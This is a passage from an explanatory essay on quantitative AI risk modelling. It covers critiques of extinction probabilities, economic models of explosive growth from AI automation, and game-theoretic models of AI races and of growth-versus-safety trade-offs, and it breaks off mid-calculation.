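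A consensus was also emerging that regulators should expect to use several models. Different questions may need different models, and comparing models can show which assumptions matter. Two models might disagree about the yearly damage but agree on which of two safeguards would prevent more of it. Few published models explain how AI's cyber abilities might cause harm, as GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* notes, so there is currently little to compare.

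Jackson and colleagues say that confidence should rise when models built on different assumptions agree. Orzack and Sober's objection to Levins applies here, because the models may share an assumption that nobody has varied. Most current models treat their parameters as independent, for example, although an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. The paper also cites weather forecasting, where averaging models works well. But forecasters can weight each model by its record, which grows every day, and AI risk models have almost no record.

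### The case against extinction probabilities

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, go further in their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, which criticises estimates such as Carlsmith's 5 percent. They think a government that restricts what people may do owes those people reasons that a sceptic could accept. A forecaster could try to persuade the sceptic with past frequencies, a theory or a record of good judgement, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these is available.

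Estimating a risk from past frequencies requires a reference class, a set of similar cases to count. Insurers have one for car accidents, but there is no known case of a civilisation building machines more capable than itself. The extinction of other species and the effects of earlier technologies are only loosely similar, and they lead to very different estimates. One reply is that every event is unique in some way, and people can still forecast elections and wars better than chance. Another is that splitting a question into steps can produce steps that have a reference class. This works well for cyberattacks, because there is a long record of criminal attacks, but not for Carlsmith's later premises, which have no precedents.

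A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a huge asteroid strike without having seen one, because they can count asteroids and calculate their orbits. But no accepted theory connects the design of an AI system to the chance that it escapes human control. Defenders of risk estimates can answer that a partial theory is better than none, and that writing it down lets other people correct it. Those are reasons to build models, but they don't make the models' estimates reliable.

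The third premise is the most original. Forecasters earn trust through their scores on settled questions, but we can learn very little from those scores about how well they forecast rare events. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1 percent chance to events whose true chance is 1 in 10,000. The usual score is the squared gap between the forecast and what happened, so she loses only 0.0001 points each time nothing happens, compared with 0.25 for a 50 percent forecast on a coin toss. We would need about 300 independent questions, with none of the events happening, to have good evidence that her 1 percent was too high. We could collect that many questions about rare political events, but not about human extinction.

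Low estimates have the same problem. If nobody can show that the risk is 5 percent, nobody can show that it is 0.01 percent either, and a regulator who ignores the risk needs a reason to think it is small. The strongest reply is that a decision about regulation implies a probability even when nobody states one. For example, a safeguard that costs $1 billion and would cut the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by a tenth is worth its cost if the chance of the disaster is above 0.1 percent. A government that rejects the safeguard as too expensive is acting as if the chance were lower.

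Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that governments may reject the safeguard for other reasons, such as doubt that it would work or concern about its effect on people's freedom. The implicit number is also only a limit, and it is no better supported than an explicit one. So the reply shows that governments can't avoid judging the risk, but not that they should trust Carlsmith's figure.

Explicit numbers also expose disagreements, as they did among Carlsmith's reviewers. A member of the SaferAI team makes this argument for the cyber models in the discussion of *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, but concedes that relying on only two benchmarks is probably the main limitation of the team's current approach. Some experts had complained that the task they saw had little to do with the step they were estimating. They could object because the connection was explicit in the model, whereas the word "significant"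 would have hidden it.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would be helpful even if the existential risk were negligible. This is good advice for cheap measures such as better computer security. But halting the training of a powerful model would be very costly if the risk were negligible, so deciding whether to do it requires judging whether the risk is high enough to justify the cost.

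### Which decisions need an accurate probability?

Some decisions need calibrated probabilities, meaning that events given a 10 percent chance happen about 10 percent of the time. An insurer needs them to set premiums, and a regulator needs them to enforce a numerical standard, such as the American limit on catastrophic aircraft failures of less than one per billion flight hours. Existential risk estimates can't meet this requirement, and the cyber models can't yet.

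A ranking is enough to choose which step of an attack to defend against first, or which ability to test next. If every estimate is ten times too high, the order stays the same. This helps explain why the Reactor Safety Study was useful. Rankings still go wrong when the errors differ between scenarios. In the espionage result, for instance, a change in the width of the ranges made AI look helpful to the defenders.

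Other decisions need only a bound on the risk. In the example of the $1 billion safeguard, it makes no difference whether the chance of disaster is 1 percent or 20, because both are far above 0.1 percent. The history of attacks can sometimes provide a bound without any model. Murray and colleagues note that the lack of biological attacks in recent years limits how high the current risk can be. If there had been none for 20 years and the annual chance of one had been constant, we could be 95 percent confident that it was below about 15 percent. That bound isn't very reassuring, and it would stop applying once AI made such attacks easier.

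Jackson and colleagues warn that many current methods may give only a lower bound on risk, since they cover a small share of the possible scenarios, and even that holds only if the estimates for those scenarios aren't too high. Suppose a regulator's limit is $1 billion of expected damage a year. If cautiously low estimates for a few scenarios already add up to $2 billion, the missing scenarios can only increase the total, and the regulator has good grounds to demand safeguards. If they add up to $200 million, the regulator doesn't know whether the total is below the limit.

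The European Code asks companies to determine that the risk is acceptable, which requires an upper bound on that risk. Scenario models can't provide one as long as the list of scenarios is open-ended. For now, they offer far more convincing evidence that a safeguard is needed, or of where it would help most, than that an AI model is safe enough to sell.

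## Which assumption decides whether AI makes the economy explode?

In the debate about AI and growth, "explosive" usually means that world output rises by more than 30 percent a year, fast enough to double in under three years. The American economy grows by about 2 percent a year. Some economic models predict an explosion within a few years of AI taking over AI research, while others with very similar equations predict that incomes in 2060 will be only slightly above their old trend.

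### One task for machines and one for people

Imagine that everything the economy produces requires two tasks. Machines do the first and people do the second. Let M be the output of the machine task, H the output of the human task and Y total output. Economists often connect them with a function that has a constant elasticity of substitution, written σ:

Y = (½M^ρ + ½H^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

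The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily firms swap one task for the other. If the human task becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to the machine task, firms use σ percent less of it relative to the machine task.

At σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula simplifies to Y = 2/(1/M + 1/H). If M and H both start at 1, so does Y. If machines then improve without limit while people do the same work as before, 1/M shrinks towards zero and Y rises towards 2 but never passes it. At σ = 2, ρ is ½ and Y = (½√M + ½√H)², so Y has no upper limit as M grows.

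| Output of the machine task | Total output at elasticity 0.5 | At elasticity 1 | At elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 2 | 2.25 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 | just under 2 | 100 | 2,550 |

If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is above 1, people can get around a scarce task by using more of a plentiful one, but if it is below 1, the scarce task limits total output. Economists call such limiting tasks weak links.

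Weak links also make damage worse. If an attack cut the output of the human task by 90 percent, total output would fall by 82 percent if the elasticity were 0.5, but by 57 percent if it were 2. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) points out that weak links may delay the benefits of AI while speeding up its risks. For example, a criminal who uses AI to hack the financial system needs to break only one link.

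The case of σ = 0.5 matches a rule about computers that the engineer Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967. If a share f of a job becomes instantaneous, the rest still takes 1 − f of the original time, so:

speed-up = 1/(1 − f)

Making half the job instantaneous doubles the speed, as in the two-task economy. Making 90 percent of it instantaneous makes the job ten times faster, and 99 percent makes it a hundred times faster, so speeding up the last few tasks matters far more than speeding up the first few.

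The Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give a version for any elasticity below 1. If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that now account for a share s of spending, output rises by a factor of:

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

At σ = 0.5 the exponent is 1, which gives Amdahl's formula. Software makes up about 2 percent of American output, so infinitely productive software work would raise output by about 2 percent. Jones and Tonetti then suppose that AI does all the work a person could do remotely at a computer, which they put at a third of the economy. Output rises by less than a fifth at σ = 0.3, the value they prefer, and by half at σ = 0.5. It more than triples at σ = 0.75.

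### Where the replaced workers go

Erdil and Besiroglu's *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) gets much bigger gains from the same kind of function. If AI does 90 percent of tasks at almost no cost and σ is 0.5, output rises a hundredfold by their calculation and tenfold by Jones and Tonetti's formula.

The two calculations treat the replaced workers differently. Jones and Tonetti's formula keeps the effort on the remaining tasks fixed. Erdil and Besiroglu assume that all the people and equipment AI replaces move to the remaining tenth of tasks, which then get ten times as much input as before.

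| Elasticity | Rise in output if replaced workers stay idle | Rise if they all move to the remaining 10% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.7-fold | 27-fold |
| 0.5 | 10-fold | 100-fold |
| 0.75 | 1,000-fold | 10,000-fold |

At an elasticity of 0.3, moving workers to the remaining tasks raises output more than the automation itself does. The right-hand column is calculated as if accountants could become nurses and electricians with no loss of skill, and the middle column as if they could do nothing useful. Both assumptions are extreme. Jones and Tonetti's full model does move workers to the remaining tasks, but their quick formula does not.

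Both columns also assume unlimited machine output. Erdil and Besiroglu warn that if AI adds at most nine times the present input to each task, output can rise at most tenfold, even if AI does every task. They estimated that all the world's computing hardware at the time could run at most about 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the American labour force.

A hundredfold rise in output is also a one-time gain. If it took ten years, output would grow by 58 percent a year, but over fifty years the rate would be under 10 percent. The growth would count as explosive only if the rise took less than about 18 years.

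### What we know about the elasticity

Economists have mostly estimated how easily machines in general replace labour in general. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a range of 0.45 to 0.87. Jones and Tonetti cite a literature survey with a mean estimate of 0.3, and more recent estimates between 0.4 and 0.7. They argue that such figures are upper limits on the elasticity between tasks, because firms also respond to expensive labour by automating more tasks.

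More evidence comes from computers' share of income. In the two-task economy, when machine output reaches 100, machines' share of all income is 1 percent at an elasticity of 0.5 and 91 percent at an elasticity of 2. Computers' share of American business income rose to about 4.3 percent during the dot-com boom and has since fallen to 3 percent, although computing power has grown enormously. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes a similar observation from Charles Jones, that American growth stayed near 2 percent even though a desktop computer has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s.

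This is good evidence about computers that needed a person to tell them what to compute, but weaker evidence about AI systems that can also do that person's job. "Constant elasticity" also assumes that the elasticity stays the same as machine output grows without limit, and nobody has tested that assumption at extremely high levels of output.

The optimists and the sceptics both use elasticities below 1, so they agree that weak links exist. They disagree about how many links will still depend on human labour, and for how long.

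### When research speeds itself up

Growth that lasts requires new ideas. A standard equation for them is:

growth rate of A = c × R^λ / A^φ

A is productivity, R is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ determines how much extra effort helps, and it is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ determines how quickly new ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates.

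With human researchers, growth can stay steady only if R^λ rises as fast as A^φ. If the number of researchers grows by n percent a year, productivity grows by (λ/φ) × n percent. If the number stays fixed, growth gradually falls toward zero.

Now let machines do all the work, including the research, and write output as Y = A × K^β, where K is the stock of machines. If output doubles and the same shares of it go to machines and research, the stock of machines eventually doubles, which multiplies output by 2^β. Research effort doubles as well, which eventually multiplies A by 2^(λ/φ). The first doubling has therefore raised the output the economy can produce by a factor of 2^(β + λ/φ). Growth keeps getting faster if that factor is more than 2, so the condition is:

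β + λ/φ > 1

On the equation's own terms, output then becomes infinite at a definite date, as von Foerster's population did.

The best-known estimate of λ/φ for the American economy, from Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020), is 0.32, which means that doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by about a quarter. If doubling the number of machines doubles output, β is 1 and the sum of β and λ/φ is 1.32, so growth explodes. While people still do much of the work, β is closer to capital's present share of income, about 0.35, so the sum is 0.67 and growth does not explode. Both cases use the same estimate for ideas and differ only in how much work is automated.

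Erdil and Besiroglu stress that growth would still explode with β as low as 0.68, even though ideas are getting harder to find. But if β is below 1 because the economy also needs land or minerals, writing output as K^β assumes an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1 between machines and those resources. With an elasticity below 1, land would increasingly limit output and β would fall as machines became plentiful, unless new ideas also reduced the need for land.

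Very fast growth may not require new ideas. In a review of the literature, Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production would by itself raise growth dramatically, because machines could build more machines, but that automating research alone might not. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that, even without technological progress, growth would pass 30 percent a year once people saved a fifth of their income, if an AI system that replaces one worker cost $15,000.

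That cost comes from an estimate of how much computation the human brain does. If the brain does ten times as much as estimated, the cost rises to $150,000, and people would have to save everything they earn. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that hardware prices were halving about every two and a half years, which would cancel a tenfold error in under a decade. An error in the estimate would therefore affect when explosive growth could happen more than whether it could.

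### An explosion confined to software

AI research might accelerate long before the rest of the economy. Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, who find better algorithms. If research effort is proportional to A, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ − φ), so it rises over time only if λ/φ is above 1. The economy-wide ratio of 0.32 is far below that, but returns in software could be higher.

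*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) splits this condition in two. Research can make AI systems cheaper to run, which increases the number of AI researchers, or more capable, which makes each researcher better. The paper's model requires adequate returns on both. If research only improves capability, the number of AI researchers stays fixed, and a fixed number of researchers, human or AI, can't sustain exponential growth.

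AI researchers also need computing power for their experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power. In its baseline model, the two are strong substitutes, so automated research could keep accelerating with a limited supply of chips. In an alternative model that accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, the elasticity is about zero, so adding AI researchers without adding chips would achieve almost nothing.

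The data were scarce, and changing the model's structure reversed the conclusion. Controlled trials, which the paper proposes as future work, would be more useful than more curve fitting. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that data could also run short, as could human labour for the parts of research that AI can't do. Benjamin Jones (2025) reaches a similar list for research in general, from cancer treatment to software design. The gain from AI depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how severe the bottlenecks are.

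### The argument from history

In 2020 David Roodman of Open Philanthropy fitted an equation with this kind of feedback, plus random shocks, to estimates of world output over about 12,000 years. The equation's central projection became infinite around 2047. Roodman took this as a sign that the world economy is unstable, and did not expect output to actually become infinite.

Tom Davidson's 2021 report, also for Open Philanthropy, connects the history to AI. For most of the past, more output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. This loop broke when richer families began having fewer children. AI could restore it, since a company can buy chips and run more AI researchers on them without waiting for the population to grow. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, Davidson tentatively put a 30 percent chance on explosive growth this century if people develop sufficiently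 advanced AI.

Estimates of ancient output are poor, and some economists think that institutions such as property rights explain growth better than the number of people does. The history also can't show that AI will replace researchers, which is a premise of the argument. But the case for an explosion doesn't need ancient data, since the condition β + λ/φ > 1 uses modern estimates. Roodman's curve adds little to that case beyond showing that growth has accelerated before.

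Erdil and Besiroglu give about even odds to widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100. They think regulation is unlikely to prevent it, and compare such regulation to England's bans on exporting machinery and on the emigration of skilled workers, which smugglers evaded from the 1780s until the bans were lifted in the 1840s. But a large data centre is harder to hide than a loom is to smuggle, and they accept that AI's need for computing power makes it easier to regulate for now.

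### Why growth might stay slow

The modern case for caution begins with *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017), which builds on William Baumol's cost disease. A string quartet needs as many musicians and minutes as it did two centuries ago, so its cost rises relative to goods that machines make more and more cheaply. As automation spreads, a growing share of spending goes to tasks that machines have not improved. Growth then depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve."

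This conclusion holds only if some essential tasks remain hard to improve. If machines take over every task in both research and production, the model of Aghion and colleagues allows a singularity too. Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) identifies a level of automation beyond which output becomes infinite in finite time.

Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) reaches a much lower figure for the next ten years, using little more than multiplication. About 20 percent of work tasks are exposed to AI, meaning that it could do them or help with them. Businesses would find it profitable to use AI in about 23 percent of those within ten years. Early experiments, on customer support and writing, suggested that AI would save about 27 percent of labour costs in the tasks it affected, or 14.4 percent of total costs. The gain in productivity is then:

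0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 = about 0.66 percent

Acemoglu lowers the total for the whole decade to about 0.53 percent because the experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn.

For small changes like these, the elasticity of substitution hardly matters, since the first-order gain is the share of costs affected times the saving. The result depends on assuming that AI in the early 2030s will do roughly what it did in those experiments and will not speed up research. If businesses used AI in all the exposed tasks, the same formula would give 2.9 percent. Jones and Tonetti report that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel replied with different input values and got 0.7 percentage points a year, about ten times Acemoglu's figure. Acemoglu's defenders can say that ten years is a short time for businesses to reorganise. His model is best read as an estimate for early AI tools that spread slowly, and it can't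 show whether AI will stay that way.

Growth is slow in Jones and Tonetti's model, even though the model includes improving machines and automated research. In their account of past growth, machines improve faster than people, so the economy gains by moving tasks from people to machines. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines they had, American businesses would have missed at least 87 percent of the productivity growth since then.

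They then project growth at two speeds of automation. In the first, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in American business as a whole. In the second, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

| | Business as a whole | Computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster machines improve than people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Share of remaining human tasks automated each year, at the start | 1.7% | 4% |
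| Economic growth | 2.5% in 2075 | nearly 10% in 2040 |
| Average income | 13% above trend in 2060 | infinite before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |
| Strength of the feedback (above 1, growth explodes) | 0.95 | 2.06 |

The business calibration has a feedback of 0.95, just below the threshold, and implies that growth would eventually reach 19 percent a year. By a rough formula in the paper, automating 1.8 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, instead of 1.7, would cross the threshold. Crossing it would make little difference for generations, because growth would accelerate so slowly. In this calibration, an economy that eventually automates every task and one that never automates 3 percent of them follow indistinguishable paths for 75 years.

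Jones and Tonetti measured past automation by asking ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and judge what share of each task machines were doing in each period. They call this "heroic". Halving the resulting automation rate cuts the 3.6-point gap between machines and people to 0.1. The estimate also fell between drafts, from at least 5 points a year in an abstract that Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) reproduced in February to at least 3 in the March draft, though the two used slightly different comparisons.

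Optimists mostly accept the equations but expect automation to happen faster. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, because it expects automation to come sooner than in even the paper's fastest scenario. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the wider disagreement to how seriously economists take bottlenecks.

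*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents the rival model. The model links several research sectors, so that better software helps people design better chips, and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation elsewhere lead to a singularity within six years. Weak links don't prevent a singularity if automation advances fast enough.

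Jones and Tonetti can reply that this condition is exactly what is in dispute. They base the speed of automation on the past 70 years, while Davidson and colleagues base it on the recent progress of AI. Neither record includes an economy in which AI does most research. The 70-year record is longer, but it includes no machine that could do a researcher's job, so it is a weak guide to what happens after one exists. The trends in AI progress are much more relevant to software than to hospitals or construction.

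*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), which feeds a logistic curve for automation into a model of the economy, states this unusually plainly: "The largest real-world uncertainty is an input, not a result." The same is largely true of the other models. If weak links hold back growth, whether it explodes this century depends on how fast machines take over the remaining human tasks, and the modeller largely sets that speed by choosing which past trend to extend.

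### What the American economy shows so far

American spending on data centres and their equipment runs at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of GDP, according to *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026). Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former White House adviser, used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to compare the economy with and without the AI boom. He estimated that building data centres had raised GDP by about 0.3 percent by the third quarter of 2026, or by 0.6 percent when the accompanying stock market boom is included.

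The figure is small because of imports. When an American company buys a $100 server from abroad, investment rises by $100, but national accountants subtract $100 of imports, so GDP doesn't change. Spending had risen above its earlier trend by 1.3 percent of GDP, and about 1 percentage point of that was imported equipment.

Furman's calculation a year earlier was much more dramatic. He found that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of GDP growth in the first half of 2025 (Fortune 2025). He was measuring a share of recorded growth, without subtracting imports or estimating what would have happened otherwise. He said at the time that without the boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices would have brought some growth elsewhere. The Fed's model explicitly compares growth with and without the boom, which is a good use of a formal model,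 although Furman warns that it is "just one model, not the definitive truth."

The estimate provides almost no evidence about explosive growth, because Furman left out any effect of AI on productivity. He thinks a small effect has begun but calls the signs "debatable and not large."

Others disagree about what the data show. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports the view that American productivity growth doubled in 2025 as businesses entered a "harvest phase". In this account, a new technology first lowers measured productivity while firms learn to use it, then raises it. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, find that AI's effect is small so far. They attribute the recent pickup mostly to causes that predate generative AI, and note that most firms use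 AI little or not at all.

CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* gives a reason to side with the Fed's staff for now. Output per hour grew by about 2.5 percent over the year to early 2026. But output per hour can rise when firms buy more equipment or work existing staff and machines harder. A measure from the San Francisco Fed that removes both effects grew by only 0.07 percent.

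This counts against Jones and Tonetti's computer-industry calibration as a description of the present, because that simulation starts in 2020 with growth already at 4.2 percent and passes 6 percent by 2030. It doesn't refute the models of explosive growth, which predict it only after AI has taken over far more work.

Acemoglu's estimate may be too low. *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (Feng, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that in July 2026 Furman guessed AI had added about half a percentage point to American productivity since 2019. Acemoglu's estimate was 0.66 percent for a whole decade. The comparison is loose, because Furman was guessing and was talking about output per hour, which also rises when firms buy equipment. Furman forecasts that productivity growth will rise from 1.5 to about 2.5 percent a year, and he rejects the 10 percent that some people in Silicon Valley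 hope for. After ten years, that extra point would leave output per hour about 10 percent higher than it would otherwise be, which is much more than Acemoglu estimated but far short of an explosion.

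## What do toy models of AI races and of the choice between growth and safety show?

Most models of explosive growth leave out the chance that the same AI could cause a catastrophe. Some toy models include both the growth and the risk, to study when developers would take that risk and when it might be worth taking. Many of the inputs are illustrative, so the numerical results are no more reliable than those inputs. The useful results are the ones that still hold under different debatable assumptions.

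### Cutting corners to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

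A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a working AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival builds a working AI. The number e measures enmity, so when e is 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability, μ, measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. If μ is 10, a team that abandons every precaution gains only one point in a contest where capabilities range over ten points.

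The paper looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team would gain by changing only its own. Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, and all choose the same s. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s − s(1 − e), or es. But the team would have won anyway in 1/n of cases, and in those it has made a disaster more likely by ε. The gain and the cost balance when:

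es/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

Safety can't exceed 1, so teams take no risks at all once μ reaches en.

If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take bigger risks than strong ones. If everyone's capability is public, the leader's choice of safety level, s, depends on its lead over the runner-up, Δ. To overtake, the runner-up must cut its own safety to s − Δ, which gives it a payoff of s − Δ. Letting the leader win gives it s(1 − e). Overtaking is therefore worthwhile only if s is above Δ/e, so a leader with a narrow lead takes a large risk to keep the runner-up from overtaking.

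The formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, μ = 2, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, μ = 1, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, μ = 1, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, μ = 2, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In the first row, each increase in information raises the danger. The most capable team wins in every version, as it would if all the teams chose full safety, so the teams give up safety without changing who wins. All of them would therefore gain from a binding agreement made before they know who is ahead.

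In the third row, making capabilities public is safer than letting each team know only its own, so more information does not always increase the danger. Adding teams can also reduce the danger. With enmity at 0.5, μ at 5 and private information, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3 percent to 1.3 percent. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and it is unlikely that all five are weak.

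"Information" here means information about capability. The model does not cover sharing safety research, or teams learning that the technology is more dangerous than they thought. Armstrong and colleagues also point out that secrecy can damage trust and make agreements harder to reach, an effect their equations leave out.

A more important omission is the possibility that nobody builds the AI. The only possible outcomes are a team's own success, a rival's success and a disaster, so no choice of parameters can produce a pause. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), states can choose a moratorium, and pausing becomes a self-interested state's best response once the risk of catastrophe passes a threshold. The threshold depends on how far apart the rivals are and on what the other state does.

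A simple example shows why the rival's choice matters. Suppose a state values its own successful AI at 1, a rival's at 0.5, a world without superintelligence at 0.8 and a disaster at 0. If the rival has paused, building is worthwhile only when the chance of disaster is below 20 percent. If the rival is building anyway, a world without superintelligence is no longer an option. If there is no disaster, joining the race gives the state an even chance of winning, worth 0.75 on average, while staying out is worth 0.5. The state will therefore join unless its own entry makes a disaster much more likely. So both states may be willing to keep a joint pause even if neither would start one alone.

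*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* uses 15 percent as its risk of catastrophe and calls the figure evidence-based. It cites surveys of researchers, whose median forecast for human extinction is often around 5 percent, although between 38 and 51 percent of them see at least a 10 percent chance of extremely bad outcomes. The paper doesn't calculate its 15 percent from those answers, so its map of which levels of risk lead to a pause is more useful than its result for that one figure.

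The race models support the conclusion that if precautions slow development and each side dislikes the other's victory, competitors will take risks that they would all prefer to avoid, and that reducing that dislike reduces the risks. The models give much weaker support to the claims that transparency is dangerous and that stopping is too risky for any competitor, because each claim depends on a choice that a modeller could reasonably make differently.

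### How much risk is faster growth worth?

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, removes the rivals and asks how long a single planner should use a dangerous AI. Each year of use makes incomes grow at a rate g and carries a chance δ of killing everyone. After T years the planner stops, and the survivors keep the income c that they have reached. Expected welfare is proportional to:

e^(−δT) × u(c), with c = c₀ × e^(gT)

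The first part is the chance of surviving. The second, u(c), is utility, which measures how good a year of life is at income c, with death counted as zero. Another year of AI is worth the danger as long as:

δ × v(c) ≤ g

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. For an average American, Jones puts a year of life at about $250,000 and consumption at about $40,000, so v is roughly 6 today.

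If g is 10 percent and δ is 1 percent, the planner stops when v reaches 10. How rich people must become before that happens depends on the shape of the utility curve. With today's income set to 1, two of the curves that Jones compares are:

logarithmic: u = 6 + ln c

levelling off: u = 7 − 1/c

The two utility curves have the same height and slope at today's income. On the logarithmic curve, every doubling of income adds 0.69, no matter how rich people already are. On the other curve, the first doubling adds 0.5, the second adds 0.25, and utility never rises above 7. A third curve, u = 6.5 − 1/(2c²), levels off even sooner and stays below 6.5.

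The last three columns below come from a second version of the model, in which the danger comes all at once when people adopt the AI. They show the highest risk worth taking for each benefit. Their top row uses an almost exactly logarithmic curve.

| Utility curve | Years of AI use | Final income | Total risk taken | Highest one-time risk for 10% growth | For infinite income | For 10% growth and lives twice as long |
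|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| Levels off | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| Levels off sooner | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

The 33 percent depends on assuming a yearly danger of 1 percent. At 2 percent, the planner never starts on any of the curves, because v is already above 5. Jones describes both danger levels as "completely made up," so the 33 percent is not a finding about AI.

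The gap between the curves is much more robust. Across all values of g and δ, his formula allows total risks of up to 63 percent on the logarithmic curve, but never more than about 5 percent on the second curve or 3 percent on the third.

If utility levels off as income rises, even infinite income is not worth much risk. It would raise utility from 6 to 7, which would justify a one in seven chance of death if income would otherwise stay at today's level forever. But ordinary growth of 2 percent a year would eventually bring utility close to 7 as well. After discounting, that growth provides half of the gain without the danger, which halves the acceptable risk to 7.1 percent.

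### What the curve claims about people

The choice of utility curve is partly a claim about psychology. The logarithmic curve implies that a person with 55 times today's income would get as much from another doubling as a person does now. Nobody has evidence about average incomes that high. Evidence from today's choices about money and danger fixes the curve's height and slope at today's income, but the two curves agree there, so this evidence cannot show which one is right.

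Comparing how much people at different incomes pay for safety could still help economists choose between the two curves. If income doubles, the dollar value of a year of life slightly more than doubles on the logarithmic curve, but more than quadruples on the second. The comparison would test the curves over the incomes people have had so far, though not over a 55-fold rise.

The choice of curve is also ethical, because the planner uses it to decide how large a chance of death is acceptable in exchange for making everyone else richer. The planner also treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of people. Jones acknowledges that many people consider extinction worse and would accept less risk. The logarithmic curve also implies that any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking for infinite income, which he calls "unappealing". It is reasonable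 to reject a curve for that reason, but a curve chosen to fit a moral judgement can't be cited as independent support for that judgement.

Longer lives change the result because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra income does. Suppose AI halves the yearly death rate from 1 percent to 0.5, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. With future years discounted at 1 percent, the total value of the future rises by a third even if nobody gets richer. That would justify accepting up to a 25 percent chance of extinction, and adding faster growth raises the limit to 29 percent on the second curve.

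Caring more about the distant future can lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on whether AI lengthens lives. When Jones lowers the discount rate, the acceptable risk on the second curve falls from 7 to 3 percent if AI brings infinite income but doesn't lengthen lives, and rises from 30 to 91 percent if AI also halves the death rate. The 91 percent figure assumes a constant birth rate, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births, doubling lifespans justifies a risk of up to 50 percent.

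So if extra income matters less and less as people get richer, that reliably favors caution only when income is the main benefit. No particular limit on acceptable risk holds under all reasonable assumptions.

Jones leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extended the model to include pauses. In August 2025 he reported an error in the code, which had searched for the best choice only among nearby options. With the code corrected, pausing was optimal in some cases where the original table had shown no pause. The table was therefore wrong in those cases even under the model's own assumptions.

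### When to launch superintelligence

Nick Bostrom, one of the authors of the race model, makes waiting the main question. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, because everyone alive will otherwise die of something else. He supposes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 by keeping death rates at those of healthy 20-year-olds. Launching at once then increases life expectancy if the chance x that it kills everyone satisfies:

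(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 97 percent

If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

The 97 percent figure compares launching now with never launching. In the next version, safety work lowers the risk over time, while people keep dying of other causes. The best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to:

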